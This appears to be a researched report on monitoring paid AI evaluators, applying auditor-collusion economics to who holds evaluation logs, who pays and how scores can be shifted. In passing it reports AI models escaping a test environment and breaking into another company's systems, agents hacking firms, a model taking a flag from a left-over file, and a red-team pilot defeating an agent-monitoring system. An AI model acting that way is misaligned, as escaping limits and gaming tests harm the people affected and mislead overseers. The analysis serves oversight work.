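# Monitoring paid evaluators that control data and fee terms in outsourced AI evaluation

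## Who hires, pays and informs whom when AI evaluation is outsourced

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or check whether a company's safety procedures work. An evaluation is outsourced when an organisation other than the company that built the system runs it.

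Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists specialised private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Regulators, buyers and the public act on what these organisations report, but usually cannot rerun the tests.

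### Delegation and its two information problems

Economists study delegation through the principal–agent model, in which a principal gives a job to an agent who knows more about it and has somewhat different interests. An intermediary is an agent who deals with, or reports on, a third party. In outsourced evaluation, the principal is whoever relies on the result and wants it to be accurate, whether a regulator, a buyer, a company board or the public. The developer is the company whose AI system is being tested. The evaluator is the intermediary, an outside organisation that runs the test and reports the result. It monitors the developer for the principal's benefit, and the principal must find a way to monitor the evaluator.

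In the standard principal-agent model, the principal pays the agent. In outsourced AI evaluation, the developer often pays the evaluator, and members of the public who rely on a safety report typically have no contract with the evaluator.

The principal is at a disadvantage when the agent has hidden knowledge or takes hidden action. Hidden knowledge is something the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, an evaluator may know that many of its test questions have leaked online, so the model may have trained on them, while the regulator sees only a high score. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. For example, an evaluator may promise ten attempts at every task, run two, and bill for ten. The two problems need different remedies. A rule that makes the evaluator disclose what it knows about its questions does not reveal the skipped attempts, which the principal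 can discover only from records or by repeating the test.

Paying for results instead of effort is a common fix for hidden action, but it works badly in evaluation. If a developer releases a model after a favourable report and nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have tested the model carefully, or the testing may have been careless and the model harmless anyway, and the principal may be unable to tell which, even years later.

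Who the principal is depends partly on why the developer brought in an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI systems (frontier models), describes three functions. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing their methods and reasoning. In robustness work, the outsider applies different methods, including attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A developer that hires a biologist to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is the main principal, and it gains little from a flattering answer. When the same developer wants an outsider to confirm a safety claim it has already made, regulators and the public are the ones who need the truth, and the developer has more reason to hope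 for a good result. One contract can cover both kinds of work.

### Four arrangements

We need a few more terms to compare arrangements. The evaluation log is the full record of a test run, and log custody means storing that record and deciding who may read or copy it. Fee terms cover what the evaluator is paid, by whom, on what basis and under what conditions. Access terms cover which models, records, staff and tools the evaluator may use, for how long, and what it may publish. The usual pattern is as follows, though individual contracts differ.

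| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the logs | Who sets the terms | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer hires an evaluator before release | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The evaluator, for tests it runs remotely; the developer, for internal records and most work on its premises | Mostly the developer | The developer's board, regulators, buyers, the public |
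| A government contracts out testing | The government | The contractor, the government or both, depending on the contract | The government sets fee terms; the developer usually controls access to unreleased models | The government and the public |
| A company buying AI hires an evaluation vendor | The buyer | Usually the vendor | Usually the vendor, through a standard contract | The buyer |
| The public relies on a leaderboard | Donors, sponsors, investors or the ranked developers | The operator, or the developers where they submit their own scores | The operator | The public, buyers, the press |

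Before a release, most outside evaluators work through an API, a connection over which their software sends prompts to the model and receives its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations take this form and give no access to the developer's live internal systems. The evaluator then has a record of what it sent and received, and the developer holds all the other data, which can be the most important. In summer 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data.

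The developer also has more power over access terms. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release, but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Payment arrangements also vary. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic funds the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, whereas METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

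A government that contracts out testing starts from a stronger position, because it pays and can write delivery of the logs into the contract. Its weakness is expertise. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, states that CAISI, the UK institute and the EU's AI Office all need subcontractors or outside expertise just to fulfil their basic mandates. Founders Pledge was explaining its own grants, so it had some reason to stress the shortage, but the Frontier Model Forum also finds few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop evaluations: by government, by government with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies. An official who buys a test from a contractor that understands it better has a hidden-knowledge problem before testing begins. The developer still mostly decides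 whether an unreleased model is available to test at all, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes current participation as voluntary and limited to a few developers.

The commercial buyer's case is closest to the textbook model, because the buyer both pays for the evaluation and relies on it. It is also the case where one organisation is most likely to control both the data and the price. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency, and hires a vendor to compare three products. The vendor runs the tests on its own platform, shows the hospital a dashboard of scores, and charges per test or by subscription. The hospital cannot easily tell whether a cheaper set of tests would have given the same ranking, or whether one of the three developers is also a customer of the vendor.

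Readers of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores, are in an even weaker position because they have no contract with the operator. They have no fee to withhold and no right to inspect anything, so they depend on what the operator publishes. The EvalEval Coalition, a research community that studies AI evaluation, notes that benchmark scores (results on a shared, standard test) routinely appear without the prompts, the model settings or even the evaluator's identity.

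### What an evaluation log contains

An invented example shows why those missing details matter. To test whether a model can break into computers, an evaluator gives it five "capture the flag" tasks, with two attempts at each. In each task, the model must find a string of text, the flag, on a target machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes extensive use of this format.

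For each attempt, the log records the exact model version and its settings, such as the step limit and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It then records the prompt, each command the model issued to its tools, the machine's output, any errors, and the model's final answer. The last entry is the score, which is 1 if the answer matches the flag and 0 if it does not.

| Task | First attempt | Second attempt |
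|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | Error: the target machine never started |
| E | 0 | 1 |

The simplest summary is successes divided by attempts. If the evaluator treats the error as a failure, the score is 4/10, or 40%. It might reasonably drop that attempt, since the model never had a chance to solve the task, and report 4/9, about 44%. Or it might count a task as solved when either attempt succeeds, reasoning that a real attacker can try twice. Under that rule, the model solved A, B and E, so the score is 3/5, or 60%.

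All three calculations are defensible, but if the developer's safety policy called for extra safeguards at 50%, the choice of calculation would determine whether they applied. A principal who receives only the figure "40%" cannot tell which rule the evaluator used, that a machine failed to start, or that there were only ten attempts. With so few attempts, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 15 percentage points.

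Open-ended answers need a judge because they can't be checked by matching a string. The AI Security Institute uses language models to grade many such answers against rubrics written by experts, and calibrates the grades against scores from human experts. The log of such a run also needs to include the rubric and the grader's output, because a lenient grader raises the score just as a more capable model would.

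*Audit Cards* (2025), drawing on 25 earlier works, proposes a checklist to standardise what evaluators report. It covers six kinds of information: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources available to the auditor, the integrity of the process, and how anyone reviewed the results. From a complete card, the principal would learn which counting rule the evaluator meant to use, but someone would have to read the log to check that the evaluator used it. Repeating the run is harder still. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, which is often difficult to get.

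Outsiders who ask for logs do not always get them. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and asked for the logs. A second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), dated 2 September, complained that the company had not released them. A letter from one member cannot compel a company to do so. These logs were a developer's records of incidents rather than an evaluator's records of a test, but in both cases outsiders depend on whoever holds the records to release them.

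### Who funds the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a rough count of who runs AI evaluations and who funds them. The researchers took 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and linked every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers tested their own models in 68% of the 519 evaluations, and outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so.

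Different developers use many of the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Much of their other funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This concentration suggests that an evaluator that loses one funder has few others to turn to, but it is not evidence that any report is biased.

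The map covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. The 68% could therefore be wrong in either direction, since developers run internal tests that they never publish and may also leave outside tests out of a system card. The figure also counts each evaluation equally, whether it was a short automated test or weeks of expert probing. The finding about developer money is more robust and is best read as a minimum, because undisclosed payments could only add to the number of evaluators with such ties.

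### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

Outside evaluation became a national political issue in the United States in September 2026, after AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms that summer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

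An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. There was little experience with this arrangement. Charnock and colleagues describe two earlier cases: the six days at OpenAI, and a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents. The pilot found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Embedding narrows the gap between what the developer knows and what the evaluator knows. It helps a principal outside the developer less, because the principal still has to trust the evaluator's account and can see even less of how the evaluator reached it.

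On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that sets out four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it as well, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. In this report's terms, the company's own board is therefore the principal. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, called the endorsement of outside evaluators a shift, because administration officials had been suspicious of the most likely candidates' ideological leanings.

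The accord gives almost no detail on how the reviews should work. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. It also does not specify a testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

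Charnock and colleagues cite two measures that impose firmer duties than the accord. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, and a European code of practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Under the accord, each developer negotiates for itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November. AFP reported that Anthropic has said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but for now Anthropic pays Accenture itself.

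## Why a paid monitor may side with the party it monitors

Anthropic's stated wish to move its evaluators onto pooled or government money reflects an old worry that whoever pays a monitor can influence what it reports. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, mostly for company auditors, foremen and regulators. The models are very simple, but they distinguish the factors that determine whether a monitor reports honestly. In these models, some obvious remedies backfire. For example, a heavier fine for the inspected company can make its inspector less reliable.

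### Evidence that a supervisor can hide

The usual starting point is a model that Jean Tirole circulated as *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) and published in revised form in 1986. It has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the productive work, and the supervisor's job is to find out about the agent. Tirole's examples include a manager, foreman and worker, and a restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter.

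In the 1986 version the hidden fact is how productive the agent is. Events run as follows:

1. The principal offers contracts to the supervisor and the agent. Pay can depend only on what the principal will later see, which is the agent's output and the supervisor's report.
2. The agent learns whether its productivity is high or low. The supervisor either obtains proof of the true level or finds nothing.
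3. If the supervisor has proof, the agent can secretly offer a payment for silence.
4. The supervisor shows the proof or claims to have found nothing. It can hide proof but cannot manufacture it.
5. The principal pays both of them as the contracts require.

A highly productive agent can reach its target with little effort, and it earns extra income as long as the principal believes the work was hard. Proof of high productivity would end that income, so the agent will pay up to that amount to suppress the proof. In AI evaluation, the developer is the agent, and the hidden fact is whether its model has a dangerous flaw. An evaluator that finds the flaw can report it or omit it.

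If the principal could see every payment between supervisor and agent, a flat salary would solve the problem, because the supervisor would earn the same whatever it reported and would have no reason to lie. A flat salary fails once the agent can pay in secret. The supervisor earns nothing extra for honesty, so even a small payment gives it a reason to stay silent. Tirole expected that most of these hidden transfers would not be money. In evaluation, a side payment is anything of value that the developer gives in return for a favourable report or silence, such as a consulting contract or early access to the next model.

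Tirole's remedy is for the principal to pay the supervisor at least as much for showing proof as the agent would pay them to hide it.

### The condition for an honest report

Auditors in real life also risk being caught later, which Tirole's supervisor does not. Adding that risk gives a simple condition for honesty.

Suppose an evaluator has proof of a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, the principal pays it a reward w on top of its ordinary fee, with w = 0 under a flat fee. If it stays silent, the developer gains G, perhaps by avoiding a delayed release, so G is the most the developer would spend on a side payment. Each dollar the developer spends is worth k dollars to the evaluator. Normally k is below 1 because the payment has to be disguised, for instance as a consulting contract that also obliges the evaluator to do some consulting. If the concealment comes to light, which happens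 with probability p, the evaluator loses L in fines, clients and standing.

Reporting is therefore worth w, and silence is worth at most kG − pL. The evaluator reports honestly if w ≥ kG − pL, or

w + pL ≥ kG.

This is a cautious test. It assumes the developer would give the evaluator its entire gain, whereas a developer that kept half would tempt the evaluator only half as much. It also assumes the evaluator cares only about its average payoff and has no scruples.

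If G = $10 million, k = 0.3 and w = 0, the largest possible side payment is worth $3 million to the evaluator, so pL must be at least $3 million to keep it honest. The chance of exposure must then be at least 20% for an evaluator that would lose $15 million, and at least 60% for one that would lose $5 million.

A small evaluator therefore needs more frequent checks. It cannot lose more than its savings, future income and reputation are worth. Each halving of L doubles the necessary p, and if L is below $3 million, no amount of checking is enough. An evaluator with $2 million to lose would take the side payment even if exposure were certain, unless the principal added a reward of at least $1 million for reporting the flaw.

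The chance of exposure, p, is usually lower than it looks, because several things have to happen before anyone learns of a concealment. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, models an auditor who hides bad news about a project. Shareholders sue only if the project fails, and even then the court may not find the auditor liable. If half of bad projects fail and the court finds the guilty auditor liable in 40% of those cases, p is 0.2. A dangerous flaw in an AI model may cause no visible incident for years, in which case p depends almost entirely on whether someone reruns the test or reads the log.

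Penalties on the developer can make collusion less likely or more likely. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) found that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. In the example, suppose a regulator adds a $10 million fine whenever an evaluator reports this kind of flaw. The evaluator's silence is now worth $20 million to the developer. Deterring the evaluator with $15 million at stake therefore takes a 40% chance of exposure instead of 20%, and no amount of checking is enough to deter the one with $5 million at stake.

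If the regulator instead fines the developer $10 million for *concealing* a flaw, the effect reverses. The developer's expected gain from silence falls to G − p × $10 million. Keeping the evaluator honest now requires a p of about 0.17 for the one with $15 million to lose and about 0.38 for the one with $5 million. A fine for the flaw itself may still be worthwhile because it gives developers a reason to build safer models, but it makes the evaluator's honesty harder to secure.

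The principal controls more of these quantities in some arrangements than in others. A government that contracts out testing can set w and part of L in the contract, and can raise p by demanding the logs. When a developer hires the evaluator, the public has little influence over any of these quantities except through the law.

### Evidence that the evaluator can also forge

Tirole's condition that the supervisor cannot fake proof matters a great deal. Economists call evidence "hard" if its holder can hide it but not fake it, and "soft" if its holder can report anything. An evaluation log is fairly hard if someone else keeps an unaltered copy. An expert's impression that a model noticed it was being tested is soft. Some choices fall between the two. In the earlier hacking example, the evaluator could lower the score from 60% to 40% by switching counting rules, without falsifying any entries.

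Tirole gives a factory example of soft evidence. An engineer samples a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty, while the owner can observe only delivery. If the engineer and the worker can secretly share money, the engineer will always report whichever number of faults earns the two of them the most, so even a skilled engineer is worthless to the owner.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that this result depends on how much the supervisor knows. If the supervisor and the agent have the same information, they can agree on the most profitable report and split the gain, so the principal's best contract ignores the supervisor's report. But if the supervisor knows more than the principal and less than the agent, it has to propose a deal without knowing what the agent stands to gain. The two then bargain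 less efficiently, and the principal can design contracts that exploit this, which makes the supervisor worth hiring.

A better-informed supervisor can leave the principal worse off. In the model, the supervisor receives a signal that is correct with a probability between one half (no better than a coin toss) and 1. The principal does equally badly at both extremes and best somewhere in between, because a more accurate signal gives the supervisor better control over the agent but also makes it easier for the two to collude.

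This is relevant to embedded evaluators, who may come to know nearly as much as the developer's own staff. If all they deliver is an opinion, their closeness to the developer could cost the principal part of what their knowledge gains. I would not push the result far, though

This result comes from a model with only two types of agent and secret contracts that the parties can fully enforce. Some models in which the supervisor can only hide evidence do not reproduce it.

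The principal is much better off when the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it. Kessler found in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* that the possibility of collusion then costs the principal nothing extra, provided the supervisor monitors the agent's effort. One plausible reason is that a bounty for proof of slacking is never paid if it keeps the agent working. AI evaluation fits this case only partly, because a careful developer can still produce a model with a dangerous flaw, and the principal then has to pay the bounty.

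*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) found that audit frequency is irrelevant when a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but helps the principal when the auditor can falsify it. This does not conflict with the honesty condition, because Kessler's frequency is how often the auditor examines the agent, whereas p depends on how often someone checks the auditor.

A developer might also pay an evaluator not to look for flaws. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to this kind of deal, in which the supervisor takes money and stops monitoring. They find conditions under which the principal can ignore the problem. Where it does matter, it is hard to detect from logs, because an evaluator that agreed to run only easy tests has no suppressed finding in its records. A second test might reveal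 the flaw, but it would not show whether the first evaluator had been bribed, careless or unlucky.

### Future contracts as a reason for silence

An evaluator can have a reason to stay silent even if nobody offers it anything, because it wants the client to come back. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the classic account of this, by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. In her account, an auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn how the client's business works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss from higher margins later.

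Suppose an evaluator charges $600,000 for a first assessment that costs it $1 million, then charges $1 million in each later year for work that costs $800,000. It needs two later years to recover its initial $400,000 loss, so it loses money overall if the developer leaves sooner. This gives the developer leverage even if it never mentions leaving.

DeAngelo also gave a reason for auditors to stay independent. An auditor that shields one client risks losing its income from all the others. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) therefore argued that large auditors, which have more of this income to lose, should be more independent than small ones.

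An evaluator can profit from hiding a client's flaw even if nobody bribes it. Suppose it has N equally profitable clients. If it reports the flaw, it loses that client and keeps N − 1. If it hides the flaw, it keeps all N unless the concealment is exposed, which happens with probability p and loses it every client. Reporting is at least as profitable when N − 1 ≥ (1 − p)N, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/N. The chance of exposure must therefore be at least 10% for an evaluator with ten clients, 50% for one with two, and 100% for one with a single client.

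Few companies build frontier models, so N is small for evaluators that depend on developers' fees. An evaluator that worked for all five AI companies that signed the White House accord alongside Nvidia would need p of at least 0.2. Evaluators with other income are less exposed. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so it has no fees to lose, although it still needs their permission to test unreleased models.

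The bond works only if the other clients would leave an auditor that outsiders no longer trust. DeAngelo assumed they would, because clients pay for an auditor that outsiders trust. That assumption fits a developer that wants to persuade sceptical regulators, but one that only needs a signature might prefer an evaluator known for leniency. Simunic and Stein raise other objections, including that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing.

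Acemoglu found that the hope of being rehired can produce collusion without any side payment only if the relationship is long-term, the auditor expects to profit from it, and the manager can credibly threaten dismissal. Auditors must also sometimes lose clients for innocent reasons. Otherwise, shareholders would treat every dismissal as a sign that the auditor had found something, and firing an honest auditor would reveal that there was something to hide. Giving an auditor extra duties makes collusion easier because it creates more innocent reasons for dismissal. A less competitive audit market also makes collusion easier. A developer that drops an evaluator could cite price, slow work or security, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

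Evidence from company auditing supports the idea that fear of losing clients keeps auditors accurate more clearly than it supports the worry that auditors give in to big clients. Lennox's *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?* found that large auditors' reports were more accurate and signalled financial distress better, after controlling for differences between clients. That fits DeAngelo's prediction, but large auditors also have more to lose in court, so the finding does not show that fear of losing clients keeps them accurate.

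*Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether auditors go easy on the clients that matter most to them. Among companies in possible distress, it found that larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a formal warning that the company may not survive. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. A large client's collapse attracts lawsuits and press coverage, so a larger client raises p and L as well as the reward for silence. This may not carry over to AI, because hidden flaws in prominent models seem less likely to come to light than bankruptcies.

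### When to pay for a second check

Kofman and Lawarree extended Tirole's model in 1993 by giving the principal another way to monitor. In their model, shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. It can be best to send in the external auditor at random, because the internal auditor could then be checked at any time and the shareholders don't have to pay for a check every time.

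The accord's arrangement only partly matches the model. Both have an internal check followed by an external one, but the model's external auditor is assumed to be incorruptible. An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for its fee is closer to the model's internal auditor, and would itself need occasional checks by someone paid by a different party.

The theory of when to verify a report goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification. In his model, a lender cannot see how much a borrower's project has earned but can pay to find out. Townsend showed that the best contract looks like ordinary debt if the lender must decide in advance which reports to verify. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The lender has no reason to investigate a borrower who pays in full, because that borrower gains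 nothing by lying.

The lesson for evaluation is to check the reports that someone would profit from falsifying. When the developer pays, those are mainly the reports that find no problems. Later economists, including Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in a 1989 paper, showed that checking such reports at random can be better than checking all of them. In their model, the principal should also reward people whose reports prove true when checked.

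The honesty condition shows how much random checking can save. Suppose evaluators issue 50 clean reports a year, and a back-check (a repeat test by a second party) costs $200,000 and always exposes a concealed flaw. As before, G = $10 million, k = 0.3 and w = 0.

| Evaluator's loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed | Back-checks per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 10% | 5 | $1 million |
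| $15 million | 20% | 10 | $2 million |
| $5 million | 60% | 30 | $6 million |
| $3 million | 100% | 50 | $10 million |
| $2 million | Over 100% | No number is enough | – |

If every evaluator would lose $15 million, checking ten of the 50 reports is enough to keep them honest, and checking the other 40 wastes $8 million a year. Real back-checks miss some flaws, so the principal would need more of them. If each check exposes only 80% of concealed flaws, the principal has to check a quarter of the reports to create a 20% chance of exposure. The principal should also check more often where more is at stake. If silence is worth only $2 million to the developer, a 4% chance of exposure is enough to keep the same evaluator honest.

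The evaluator must not be able to predict which reports the principal will check, or it will be honest only in those. The principal also has to keep checking after years of finding nothing. If the scheme works, the back-checks find no concealment and look like a waste of money, but cutting them lowers p and makes concealment tempting again.

Tolerating a little dishonesty is sometimes cheaper than preventing it. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so must reward both for refusing bribes. In the running example without any checks, w would have to be $3 million for each flaw. If evaluators find ten flaws a year and nine of the ten evaluators would have reported theirs anyway, the principal spends $30 million for one additional report. That expense may be worthwhile if the flaw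 could help someone make a pathogen, but not if it is minor.

### Why bounties can produce false alarms

An evaluator that has found nothing may also claim the reward w, by exaggerating an ambiguous result or inventing a flaw. Raising w therefore has a drawback, although it seems an easy fix, particularly for small evaluators.

Let q be the chance that a false alarm comes to light and M what the evaluator then loses. An evaluator with nothing to report stays honest only if w ≤ qM. Together with the earlier condition, this means that the reward has to satisfy

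kG − pL ≤ w ≤ qM.

There may be no reward that is large enough to get real flaws reported but small enough not to encourage false alarms. With L = $5 million and p = 0.4, the evaluator needs a reward of at least $1 million to report a real flaw. But if a false alarm has a 10% chance of being discovered (q = 0.1) and discovery would also cost the evaluator $5 million, any reward above $500,000 encourages false alarms. The principal can solve this by checking more clean reports, which lowers the reward needed, or by also checking reported flaws, which raises q. Developers have an interest in disproving false alarms, which also helps raise q if they can see the logs.

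Acemoglu found that in a one-off version of the model where the auditor can hide real problems or report false ones, the manager pays the auditor even when nothing is wrong, because otherwise the auditor would report a problem and collect the bonus. Shareholders do not mind, because the manager covers part of the auditor's pay. In AI evaluation, this would amount to allowing the monitor to extort the party it monitors.

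Whether bonuses or penalties work better depends on which kind of collusion the principal is trying to stop. In Acemoglu's one-off model, bonuses are the cheaper tool. The threat of lawsuits is harmful in that model if the auditor can lie in both directions, but a moderate legal penalty helps if the auditor can only hide bad news. In the long-run version, where auditors stay silent to keep a profitable client, a flat fee with a legal penalty works better than bonuses, because bonuses make the job more lucrative and so give the auditor more reason to stay silent. The long-run version seems to fit developer-paid evaluation better, since evaluators have repeat business and a small number of clients.

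### What the model leaves out

Many evaluators do not decide whether to be honest purely by weighing gains and losses, as the honesty condition assumes. Some would refuse any side payment because of professional norms or because they took the job out of concern about AI. The 1996 model allows for such people but treats their number as fixed. In practice, their number may change, because an organisation that starts to depend on developers' fees may hire and promote different people from one that does not.

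The condition also doesn't capture that an evaluator has a reputation with developers, donors, governments and possible recruits, who want different things. A harsh report might lose a developer's goodwill but win a donor's. If an evaluator's donors worry about AI risk, the extra funding that follows an alarming result works like a bounty, with the same danger of false alarms. L is a single number, so it cannot show these separate effects, and a principal who looks only at developers' money will miss them.

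A monitor can also be biased without deciding to deceive. *Contingent economic rents* reports an experiment with 73 partners from four of the five largest accounting firms, which varied whether the auditor had underbid to win the client and whether the client also bought other services. The prospect of future income strengthened the partners' desire to keep the client and led them to interpret information in the client's favour before they reached a judgement. Penalties for concealment do little to prevent this, because the auditor does not know it is concealing anything. Changing where the money comes from might do more, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides direct evidence on this.

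Honest error is the most practical complication. When a back-check contradicts a clean report, the evaluator may have lied, or it may have run a reasonable test and missed something. If the principal cannot tell which happened, the penalty falls on honest and dishonest evaluators alike. Suppose one clean report in ten misses a real flaw by accident, the principal exposes a fifth of these misses, and each exposure costs the evaluator $15 million. Even an honest evaluator then loses an average of $300,000 per clean report. It will raise its fee by at least that much or turn the work down, and small evaluators will probably leave first. But honest errors also make back-checks more valuable than the table suggests, because a principal who would never catch a liar still learns which models have flaws.

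## What control of the evaluation logs makes possible

The evaluation logs can often show whether an evaluator lied or made an honest mistake, so whoever holds them controls much of what the principal can learn. The holder can also change a score without falsifying anything. One way is to switch counting rules, as in the earlier five-task example.

### How a score can move without a false entry

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and runs the whole test three times with the same settings.

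| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 42 | 38 | 46 |
| Failed | 30 | 33 | 27 |
| Model refused to try | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Test software crashed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Task turned out to be impossible | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Score, all 100 tasks** | 42% | 38% | 46% |
| **Score, leaving out crashes and impossible tasks** | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| **Score, leaving out refusals as well** | 58% | 54% | 63% |

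The scores range from 38% to 63%, although every entry is true. A developer would prefer 38% if it wanted its model to stay below a safety threshold for hacking, and 63% if it were selling the same model as a security tool.

The simplest way to change the reported score is to choose which runs count. The average over all 100 tasks is 42%, but a log holder that reports only the third run can claim 46%. The advantage grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N runs exceeds the true score on average by about 0.6σ for N = 2, 1.5σ for N = 10, and 2σ for N = 27.

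The log holder may also decide how to score refusals, crashes and broken tasks. Refusals belong in the total if the principal wants to know what happens when an ordinary user asks for help with an attack. Leaving them out makes sense if the principal wants to know what the model could do for someone who has got past its safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about that.

Broken tasks can matter even more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the targets in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If the true share is 35%, a perfect model scores 65% unless the evaluator removes those tasks. Scoring rules can also be flawed by accident. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one of its scores used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after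 a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena changed the rule in September 2026.

Withholding records prevents others from checking any of these choices, and it can hide problems that no summary reveals. Suppose that in nine of its 46 successes in run 3, the model found the answer in a file someone had left on the machine instead of breaking in. Its real score would be 37%, but only someone who read the transcripts would know.

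Finally, the holder can share logs with some parties and not others. If a developer receives the transcripts of 20 tasks that its model failed in run 1, and trains the next model until it solves all 20, the score rises from 42% to 62%. The new model may be no better at other hacking tasks. Rivals without the transcripts cannot do the same, so the ranking changes too. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had funded, raised this concern in 2025.

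### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, a company called LMArena and later Arena, turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

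The operator holds the full record of prompts and votes. Developers that serve their own models receive the prompts sent to those models. Everyone else sees the ranking and whatever data the operator publishes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct what the operator had not published. They combined several sources covering two million of these contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests from the live site for three months to identify unreleased models competing under anonymous labels. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than they expected.

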